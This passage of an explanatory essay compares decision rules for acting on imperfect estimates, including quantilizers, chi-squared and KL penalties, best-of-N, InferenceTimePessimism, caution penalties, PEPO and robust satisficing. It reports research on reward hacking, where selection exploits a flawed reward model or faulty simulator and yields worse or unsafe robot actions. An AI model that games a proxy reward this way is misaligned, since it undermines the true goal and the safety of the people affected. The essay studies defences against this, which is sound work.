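Σ P(a) · c(a) = Σ [ P(a) / √p(a) ] · [ √p(a) · c(a) ] ≤ √( C · Σ p(a) · c(a)² )

If the agent knows the average squared error under the base distribution, it can therefore limit its own expected error by keeping C low. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this argument in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) to recommend chi-squared penalties over KL penalties in reinforcement learning. Gains cannot offset losses when errors are squared, so the limit holds even if hidden gains are unlimited.

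For the four plans, the average squared hidden cost under the base distribution is about 232. The 0.1-quantilizer has a coverage of 3.8, so its hidden cost is at most √(3.8 · 232), or about 30. The limit of 1/q times the average hidden cost is looser, at 58.8.

To use the tighter limit, the agent must know more about its errors. Suppose a one-in-a-million answer has a hidden cost of a million, and no other answer has a hidden cost. The average cost is 1, but the average squared cost is a million. A chi-squared divergence limit of 100 would let the agent choose this answer 1% of the time, for an expected cost of 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer has almost the same divergence, 99, but its expected cost is at most 100. An agent that knows the average error but not the average squared error is safer with a cap on each ratio.

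This table compares four rules when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and no answer may become more than ten times as likely:

| Rule | How probability changes with the score | Average estimate | Coverage | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | ten times as likely above 0.9, zero below | 0.95 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty | rises in a straight line from zero at 0.8 | 0.93 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
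| Best-of-10 | rises with the ninth power of the score | 0.91 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| KL penalty | rises exponentially | 0.90 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The quantilizer gets the highest estimate for a given cap on the ratio, the chi-squared rule for a given coverage, and the KL rule for a given KL divergence. The choice between them depends on which of these quantities controls the harm. The KL rule looks moderate here only because the scores never exceed 1 and the penalty is large enough to keep every ratio below ten.

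### How much a flawed reward model allows

Selecting answers more aggressively by their reward model scores can make them worse, a pattern that became widely known through *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). As in the optimizer's curse, the selected answers are less good than predicted, but they can also get worse as selection increases. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) calculates how well any selection method could do.

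The reward model's error, ε², is its average squared error on answers from the base model. The system's regret is the average true reward of a comparator's answers minus that of the system's own, where the comparator can be any better way of answering. Coverage is now a property of the comparator, and it is high if the comparator relies on answers that the base model rarely gives.

For any method of selection and any coverage C of at least 16 that the base model allows, they prove that there is some problem on which the method's regret is at least

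¼ · √(C · ε²)

The reason is that a reward model can have large errors on rare answers even when its average error is small. If good answers make up a share 1/C of what the base model writes, the reward model could be wrong by ε√C on every one of them without its average squared error exceeding ε². A system that has only the scores cannot tell whether these answers are good.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors, regret is at most

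R · C · ln(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The left-hand term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The right-hand term rises, because the system picks from roughly the top 1/N of answers, where the errors can be as large as ε√N. They also construct problems in which the regret really does grow like this.

Suppose R is 1, C is 10 and ε is 0.001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best N is about 460, which gives a regret of about 0.02. At N = 10,000 the regret is about 0.1. The lower limit for any method is about 0.003, so the regret of best-of-N can be well above the limit even with the best N. The developer may also have no way to find the best N, which can differ between prompts.

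Best-of-N does much better if the comparator never makes any answer much more likely than the base model does. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the base model is right 5% of the time, and the comparator gives only right answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Each right answer is then 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the base model, and a well-chosen N of a few times 20 brings best-of-N close to the lower limit.

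### Inference-time pessimism

The weakness of best-of-N is that N does two jobs. It determines how many answers the system searches and how strongly it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a chi-squared penalty. "Pessimism" here means avoiding options whose estimates could be badly wrong. If V(y) is the score of answer y, the algorithm aims to return it with probability

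P(y) = p(y) · max( 0, (V(y) − λ) / β )

Answers that score below the cutoff λ get no probability, and those above it gain in proportion to how far above it they are. The developer sets β, which controls caution, and λ then has to make the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and finds the value of λ for which the average of max(0, (V(y) − λ)/β) is 1.
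2. It draws more answers and considers them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, max(0, (V(y) − λ)/β).
3. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none of them, it returns one last draw from the base model.

No answer becomes more than about R/β times as likely, so the algorithm needs only about that many draws, apart from a logarithmic factor. A KL penalty can raise an answer's probability by a factor that grows like exp(R/β), so sampling from the KL rule in the same way could take an impractical number of draws. If R/β is 20, the two factors are about 20 and almost 500 million.

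With the best β, √(ε²/C), the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In the example above, this takes roughly 3,000 draws instead of 460, but the regret falls from about 0.02 to about 0.003. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, because β alone determines how much weight the algorithm gives the scores. Performance that starts out better than the guaranteed level can still decline as N grows, but it will not fall below that level.

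The best β depends on ε and C, which the developer may not know. The same problem arises in choosing other limits, such as the radius of a ball around a reference model. But a wrong β does not become more harmful as computing power grows, unlike an N that increases with computing power.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school-level mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry questions in a general exam (MMLU). They generated 20,000 answers to each prompt and used four reward models of different sizes. These are the percentage improvements in accuracy over a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with best-of-N at N = 8,192 and InferenceTimePessimism at its best β:

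| Task | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | Gemma | 7.6 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | Llama | 25.4 | 24.5 |
| MMLU | ArmoRM | 16.2 | 21.1 |
| MATH | Gemma | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| MATH | Llama | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| MATH | ArmoRM | 21.7 | 26.7 |

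Many of these differences are not statistically significant. InferenceTimePessimism helped most clearly on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, OASST. There it roughly preserved the accuracy the language model had without selection, whereas best-of-N lowered it.

The comparison also favours the new algorithm, which ran at its best setting while best-of-N used a fixed and very large N. Huang and colleagues point out that the questions have right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal for such questions. They expect a larger difference when graders also judge the quality of the reasoning, but have not tested this. So far, the experiments show more clearly that the algorithm protects against choosing too large an N than that it gives better answers than a well-chosen N.

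### Doubting individual scores

The chi-squared penalty discourages unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative, because it also discourages unusual answers that are actually better. They lower the scores of individual answers instead.

Their method, which they call caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features, using ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones. The system then returns the answer with the highest value of

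score − λ · (squared prediction error)

where λ here sets the strength of the penalty. It is similar to subtracting a margin for sampling error from each plan's estimated value, except that the margin comes from how unfamiliar the answer looks. The method costs little, since computing the prediction error takes about as much work as computing the score.

Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST as the reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two sets of questions show whether caution carries over to unfamiliar problems. The table gives accuracy at the best N for each method and at N = 512:

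| Questions | Score only: best N, N = 512 | Caution only: best N, N = 512 | Both: best N, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Ordinary best-of-N almost completely fails on BigBench-Hard at N = 512, and caution prevents most of the damage. But on both sets of unfamiliar questions, the system does best when it ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar-looking answer. This suggests that the scores did harm there. Part of caution's success may therefore come from typical answers being correct more often on these questions, which need not be true of tasks that call for an unusual answer.

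When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, keeping the strength of caution the same, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. They also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting where reward is a linear function of an answer's features.

The original limit still holds when caution is added, because no answer becomes more than N times as likely under any fixed way of scoring the draws. A developer who combines caution with a modest N therefore has some protection even if the predictor fails to recognise a bad answer. That protection is weak at N = 512, since a bad answer could become up to 512 times as likely.

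### Requiring several models to agree

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one, without a separate reward model. It can also over-optimise, because it treats preferences inferred from limited data as exact. A chi-squared version exists, but it assumes that the answers in the data came from the model being trained. Developers often use answers from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see.

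Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, use disagreement between models instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one version of the model on each. To save memory, the versions share most of their parameters and differ only in small added components. Apart from a correction that puts the versions on a common scale, the combined system gives each answer a probability proportional to

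min over versions of (the version's probability for the answer)

Suppose three trained versions give answer A probabilities of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.03, and answer B probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. Averaging would favour A, at 0.27 against 0.22. PEPO uses the lowest probability for each answer, 0.03 for A and 0.20 for B, which makes B almost seven times as likely as A. This applies the idea behind maximin to each answer, with the trained versions as the set of models, but the system still draws its answer at random instead of always giving the one with the best worst case.

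The system can sample from this distribution without calculating it for every possible answer. It draws an answer from one version, then accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest weight any version gives that answer divided by the weight given by the version that produced it. If the versions disagree strongly, the system rejects most draws and takes longer to respond. Barla and colleagues also describe an approximation that uses less computation by combining the versions one token at a time.

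When the number of prompts and answers is finite, the amount of data PEPO needs provably depends on how well the data cover the good policy it is compared with. Ordinary direct preference optimisation needs data that cover every policy it might learn, because a badly covered policy can look best by mistake. The ideal number of versions is the smallest that makes the combination reliably pessimistic, since each extra version leaves less data for the others.

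Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently improved on direct preference optimisation for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and also worked well on a 34-billion-parameter model. They found that the number of versions mattered more than the size of a further adjustment for uncertainty during training.

Training models on separate parts of the data exposes errors that come from having too few examples, because the models make different mistakes. Like other rules that rely on disagreement between models, this does not help when all the models make the same mistake, as they would if the people who compared the answers consistently preferred confident but false ones.

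## The rules compared when their assumptions fail

The table gives the estimated value and the worst expected value of each rule's choice among the four plans. The worst expected value is what the choice would be worth if every plan were at the bottom of its range. The last column lists what the agent must know or choose. Rules that use chances or ranges also need the payoffs.

| Rule and choice | Estimated value | Worst expected value | What the agent must know |
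|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximisation: extreme | 32 | −100 | chances of success |
| The same, with shrunken estimates: ambitious | 16 | 2 | chances, their likely errors, a prior |
| Outcome maximin: doing nothing | 0 | 0 | each plan's worst outcome |
| Expected-value maximin: routine | 8 | 7 | ranges |
| Minimax regret, single plan: routine | 8 | 7 | ranges, every available option |
| Minimax regret, randomising: 51% ambitious, 49% extreme | 23.8 | −48 | ranges, every available option |
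| CARA, a = 0.01: ambitious | 16 | 2 | chances, a degree of risk aversion |
| CVaR, worst half: routine | 8 | 7 | chances, a fraction of cases |
| Ball of radius 0.01: ambitious | 16 | 2 | chances, a radius |
| Floor of 2: ambitious | 16 | 2 | chances, ranges, a floor |
| Imitation | 9.0 | 3.1 | base distribution |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 13.1 | 2.0 | base distribution, a ranking of the plans, q |
| Best-of-10 | 17.3 | −7.6 | ten draws from the base distribution, a ranking, N |

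Expected-value maximin and single-plan minimax regret agree here, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that maximin and minimax regret agree only in special cases.

On a graph with the worst expected value along the bottom and the estimated value up the side, the best available combinations lie on two straight lines that meet at the ambitious plan. The line from the routine plan to the ambitious plan is steep, because lowering the worst expected value by 5 raises the estimated value by 8. The line from the ambitious plan to the extreme plan is almost flat, because lowering the worst expected value by another 102 raises the estimated value by only 16.

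An agent that knows the ranges can reach any point on these lines. For a guarantee of 2.0, it gets an estimated value of about 16.0, while the 0.5-quantilizer gets 13.1, so not knowing the ranges lowers the estimated value by 2.9. The quantilizer takes the routine plan 40% of the time, which would add 2 to the guarantee, but its 2% chance of taking the extreme plan cancels that gain. Quantilizers with q between 0.01 and 0.3 are on the flat line because they mix only the ambitious and extreme plans, but an agent that doesn't know the ranges can't tell how little they guarantee.

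### Breaking one assumption at a time

Suppose the ambitious plan's true chance of success is 0.3, outside its range of 0.60 to 0.90, and the other estimates are right. The plan is worth 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 40 = −19. An agent with a floor of 2 takes it and averages −19. With a floor of 0, the agent would mix in a little of the extreme plan and average about −18. The 0.5-quantilizer takes the ambitious plan only 58% of the time and averages about −7. Expected-value maximin still averages 8, but only because the error is not in the routine plan, which it chose. If the routine plan's true chance were 0.3 instead, that plan would be worth −4, and the agent with a floor of 2 would still average 16.

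Suppose the ranges are right but the base distribution is bad, giving the extreme plan a probability of 20% instead of 1% and the routine plan 31% instead of 50%. The 0.5-quantilizer then takes the extreme plan 40% of the time, and its worst expected value falls from 2 to about −39. Its expected hidden cost is still at most twice that of the base distribution, but the base distribution's hidden cost is now much larger. The agent would not detect the problem from its own figures, because its estimated value rises from 13.1 to 22.2. The floor rule doesn't use the base distribution, so it is unaffected.

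In a third case, the agent is confidently wrong about the extreme plan. It estimates the chance of success at 0.99, with a range of 0.97 to 1, but the plan cannot work. Maximin and the floor rule take the plan because even the bottom of the range is high. The 0.5-quantilizer still takes it only 2% of the time.

The table gives the true expected value of each rule's choice. In the first two columns, the other plans are worth what the agent estimated. In the last column, every plan is worth the lowest value in its range.

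| Rule | Ambitious plan's chance is 0.3 | Extreme plan cannot work | Base distribution is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value maximisation | 32 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected-value maximin | 8 | −100 | 7 |
| Floor of 2 | −19 | −100 | 2 |
| Imitation | −1 | 8 | −17 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | −7 | 10 | −39 |
| Drop plans that could be worth less than 0, then 0.5-quantilize | −8 | 10 | 3 |

Outcome maximin gets 0 in every column because it always chooses inaction. Each of the other rules fails badly when an input it relies on is wrong. Maximising relies on the estimate. The rest rely partly on a range, a radius, a prior or a base distribution instead, and an agent using one of them needs a reason to think that this input is more reliable than the estimate.

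The rule in the last row uses both the ranges and the base distribution. It avoids the largest losses because it is likely to choose the extreme plan only if both inputs are wrong about that plan. If no input is wrong, the rule has an estimated value of 12.7 and a guarantee of 4.1, so adding the second check loses little here. It does not help with the ambitious plan, which the ranges and the base distribution both wrongly favour.

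Even among robust rules, the best choice depends on the kind of error expected. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares ways of measuring distance from a reference model in a portfolio problem. One is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Robust portfolios built with total variation offered the best trade-off when the actual errors were also of the total-variation kind.

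### Choosing from a fixed set of data

The stress tests use errors picked by hand. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, ask whether theory can rank the rules over all possible problems. Their agent has a fixed record of how each option performed and must choose one without collecting more data. It scores option i, which the record shows nᵢ times, as

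average result + α / √nᵢ

A negative α makes the agent pessimistic about options with little data, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 makes it neutral. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over 10,000 trials and another has averaged 0.5 over four. With α = −1 their scores are 0.59 and 0, so the agent chooses the first. With α = 1 their scores are 0.61 and 1, so it chooses the second.

Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of agent are minimax optimal, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, as long as α is not too large in either direction. The agents' largest possible regret shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of trials of the least-tried option. No rule can do much better in the worst case, where the agent cannot tell whether that option is good.

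The rules can still perform very differently on a particular problem. Pessimism does well if the record includes many trials of a good option, while optimism does well if the record covers all the bad options and neglects the good ones. Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there are problems where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of some other minimax-optimal rule.

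To favour pessimism they need a further criterion, which judges regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, even for someone who knows which option is best. Suppose each true value is within bᵢ of its estimate, and the agent picks the option c with the highest lower bound, estimate minus bᵢ. Let b be the best option. Then

μ_b − μ_c ≤ μ_b − (estimate of c − b_c) ≤ μ_b − (estimate of b − b_b) ≤ 2 · b_b

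The option a pessimist chooses is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The pessimist's regret is therefore small whenever the record contains many trials of the best option, even if it contains few of the others. Neutral and optimistic agents lack this protection. In one example, the better of two options is worth 0.1 more, and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1. If the worse option has only one trial, a neutral agent picks it at least 46% of the time, no matter how many trials the better one has.

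When there are more than a few options, pessimism also does best on most of the problems that Xiao and colleagues consider. If five of ten options have plenty of data, the pessimist's regret bound is lower than the optimist's for at least 99.6% of the possible sets of five. With only two options, each rule does better half the time. Simulations gave the same pattern.

This is a good argument for pessimism when earlier decision-makers often tried sensible options. It is weaker when they avoided the best option, as people may have done with a new treatment. A pessimist therefore relies on the choices of the people who produced the record, much as a quantilizer relies on its base distribution.

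### Several rules on one problem

In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well off people are under the current policy and what share of them would prefer a new one, but not how much better or worse off each person would be. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the new policy's worst-case average utility is always below the current policy's average, so a maximin planner keeps the current policy whatever the vote. A minimax-regret planner switches if the share who prefer the new policy is larger than average utility under the current one. For example, if average utility is 0.6, a 65% vote is enough. A Bayesian whose estimate is the midpoint of the possible values would make the same choice, so the minimax-regret planner acts as if it had a prior without stating one.

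Caution can also favour action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) scored 100 climate policies under 100 model structures and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret or, alternatively, the smallest average regret. As the title indicates, accounting for uncertainty about the models favoured faster emissions cuts.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested several selection rules using a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate by having the arm respond too weakly or too strongly, or by adding about 10 cm of noise to the predicted positions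 of objects. They ran each of 60 simulated tasks ten times.

They also tried a softened version of best-of-N, which draws a proposal with probability proportional to exp(β · score), after rescaling the scores. This has the same form as the rule with a KL penalty. Each cell gives the share of attempts that finished the task safely, then the share with a safety violation:

| Rule | Arm too weak | Arm too strong | Noisy positions |
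|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8%, 10.3% | 43.8%, 10.3% | 43.8%, 10.3% |
| Best-of-75 | 48.7%, 7.8% | 47.8%, 9.5% | 44.5%, 9.8% |
| Softened best-of-75 | 53.0%, 5.2% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Best-of-75 with an accurate simulator scored 49.8% and 4.5%. Selection helped on average even when the simulator was faulty, and softening it seemed to help a little more. But the softened results use a different β for each error (16, 8 and 2), and no single value was best on both measures for every error. The gains in safe completion over best-of-75 are at most about one and a half standard errors if the attempts were independent. Softened selection finished safely more often than best-of-75 with an accurate simulator under either arm error, though not with noisy positions. The scoring may have been part of the problem, since it covered only the next five steps.

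Some results also run opposite to the averages. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, when the arm was too strong, raising N from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Softening, combined with reweighting safety and progress to suit the simulator's errors, raised safe completion in this group to 86%. On 57 held-out tasks, the same method made little difference when the arm was too strong and worsened results when it was too weak.

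Khattar and colleagues also tested a rule resembling a floor, which discards every proposal that the simulator predicts to be unsafe and takes the highest-scoring of the rest. On 40 of the tasks with noisy positions, it chose an unsafe action that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe in 95 decisions with five proposals and in 161 with 75. The filter and the score came from the same faulty simulator, so considering more proposals turned up more of the errors they shared. The same failure occurred in the stress test where the agent's range for the extreme plan was as wrong as its estimate.

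For language models, the ranking of rules can change with the measure of success. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared rule is close to optimal for average reward. But *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, is optimal for win rate, or how often a system's answers beat another system's.

The weight on caution is one of the easier settings to get roughly right. When Yu and colleagues varied it, accuracy on school mathematics with 512 answers was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. A developer who chose a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 would have got most of the benefit.

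### When the size of the error is unknown

Machine-learning predictions are often accurate, but it may be possible to rule out only errors far larger than the typical ones. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that a robust rule that allows for every remaining error may then guarantee almost nothing. Minimax regret can be even less protective than trusting the prediction, because it gives missed gains in the best cases as much weight as losses in the worst.

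One proposal is to compare each decision with the best robust choice the agent could make if it knew how large the error in its probability estimates could be. The agent calculates how far each decision falls short for every possible size of error and, in one version, chooses the decision whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Suppose the agent applies this to the four plans with balls of every radius up to 0.1. At a radius of 0, the extreme plan is best, at 32, so the ambitious plan falls short by 16 and the routine plan by 24. These are the largest shortfalls for those two plans. The extreme plan falls short by 97 at a radius of 0.1. The agent therefore takes the ambitious plan. It would do the same for any maximum radius between about 0.005 and 0.75, but would take the extreme plan below that range and the routine plan above it.

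The agent now needs only a rough upper limit on the radius instead of a single value. But like minimax regret, the method depends on which options are listed. Without the extreme plan, the agent would switch to the routine plan at a maximum radius of about 0.22.

A related difficulty is that a possibility usually counts either fully or not at all. Dominitz and Manski (2026) address this in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* by giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so the agent can take one possibility more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

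The agent can multiply each regret by the membership of the case in which it occurs. Without the extreme plan, minimax regret selects the ambitious plan, whose largest regret is 7, compared with 16 for the routine plan. If we add a case in which the ambitious plan's chance is only 0.3, its regret there could be 9 + 19 = 28. If this case has full membership, the agent switches to the routine plan, but if its membership is below about 0.57, the agent keeps the ambitious plan.

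The same weighting works badly with maximin. If an option is worth 5 in a real possibility and 10 in an impossible one, multiplying by memberships of 1 and 0 gives scores of 5 and 0, so the impossible case sets the minimum. Dominitz and Manski show that weighted regret and weighted expected value avoid such problems, though the agent still has to choose the memberships. They also discuss setting bounds on how good or bad an unlisted possibility could be.

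### Robust satisficing

In long-term policy, analysts may have no defensible range and no record of sensible decisions to imitate. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposed robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this rule as a norm for users of Robust Decision Making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND.

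In one application of the method, analysts simulated a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions to find a policy that was never far from the best. The combination did better than the tax alone when serious climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both reasonably likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad's case starts from the danger of optimising for a best guess when the resulting policy could be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule respond by letting one or two extreme distributions decide. Robust satisficing counts the moderate ones too. It scores an option by

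the share of distributions p in C for which EVₚ(a) ≥ t

where C is the set that the evidence allows and t is the threshold for a good-enough result. For the four plans, if the agent counts every chance within a range equally, the scores are:

| Threshold | Doing nothing | Routine | Ambitious | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | **100%** | 86% | 52% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | **62%** | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 14% | **45%** |

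An agent with a low threshold takes the routine plan, but one with a threshold of 20 takes the extreme plan. The rule also ignores how far an option falls below the threshold, so a loss of 100 counts the same as a gain of 19.

A critic can object that a share of distributions is effectively a probability, because weighted distributions can be averaged into a single one, which the agent was trying to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that when evidence is truly imprecise, no distribution in the set is the correct one, so the weights do not measure the chance that any of them is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it fails if the agent counts possible states of the world instead, because exactly one of those is true.

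Suppose the agent choosing among the four plans cannot defend any ranges, so it counts every chance from 0 to 1 equally. At a threshold of 5, the routine plan is good enough in 25% of cases, the ambitious plan in 36% and the extreme plan in 90%. The agent takes the extreme plan, whose prize is so large that it meets the threshold even with a small chance of success. Counting the cases equally has the same effect as assuming that a chance of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.1, which is a strong assumption for an agent that claims to know nothing about the chances.

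Another objection is that an agent could count the distributions on which an option is best, rather than those on which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to voting, where each distribution is a voter. Suppose 60% of voters favour combining a tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone. If the combined policy is split into two versions that get 30% each, the tax alone wins. Approval voting avoids this by letting people vote for every option they find acceptable, since supporters of one version would probably approve of the other.

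The argument requires a fixed threshold, but users of Robust Decision Making usually define "good enough" by regret, so adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold instead, partly because a catastrophe is just as bad when nothing could have prevented it. They acknowledge that approval voting may not be the best voting method and regard this as the strongest obstacle to their argument.

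An agent with a best estimate can instead define a plan's robustness as the largest error under which the plan is still good enough. At a threshold of 5, the routine plan is good enough within a radius of 0.092 around the estimate, the ambitious plan within 0.067 and the extreme plan within 0.003, so the agent takes the routine plan. A robust agent that started with a radius of 0.092 would make the same choice. Kurtz and van Parys argue more generally that, under common mathematical conditions, satisficing rules amount to robust optimisation. The satisficing agent sets a target instead of a radius, which may be easier if it knows what it needs better than how wrong its estimate could be.

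There is not yet enough experience to tell whether robust satisficing works for long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad note that its users have evaluated how people use and perceive its tools, but that the policies' results are still decades away.
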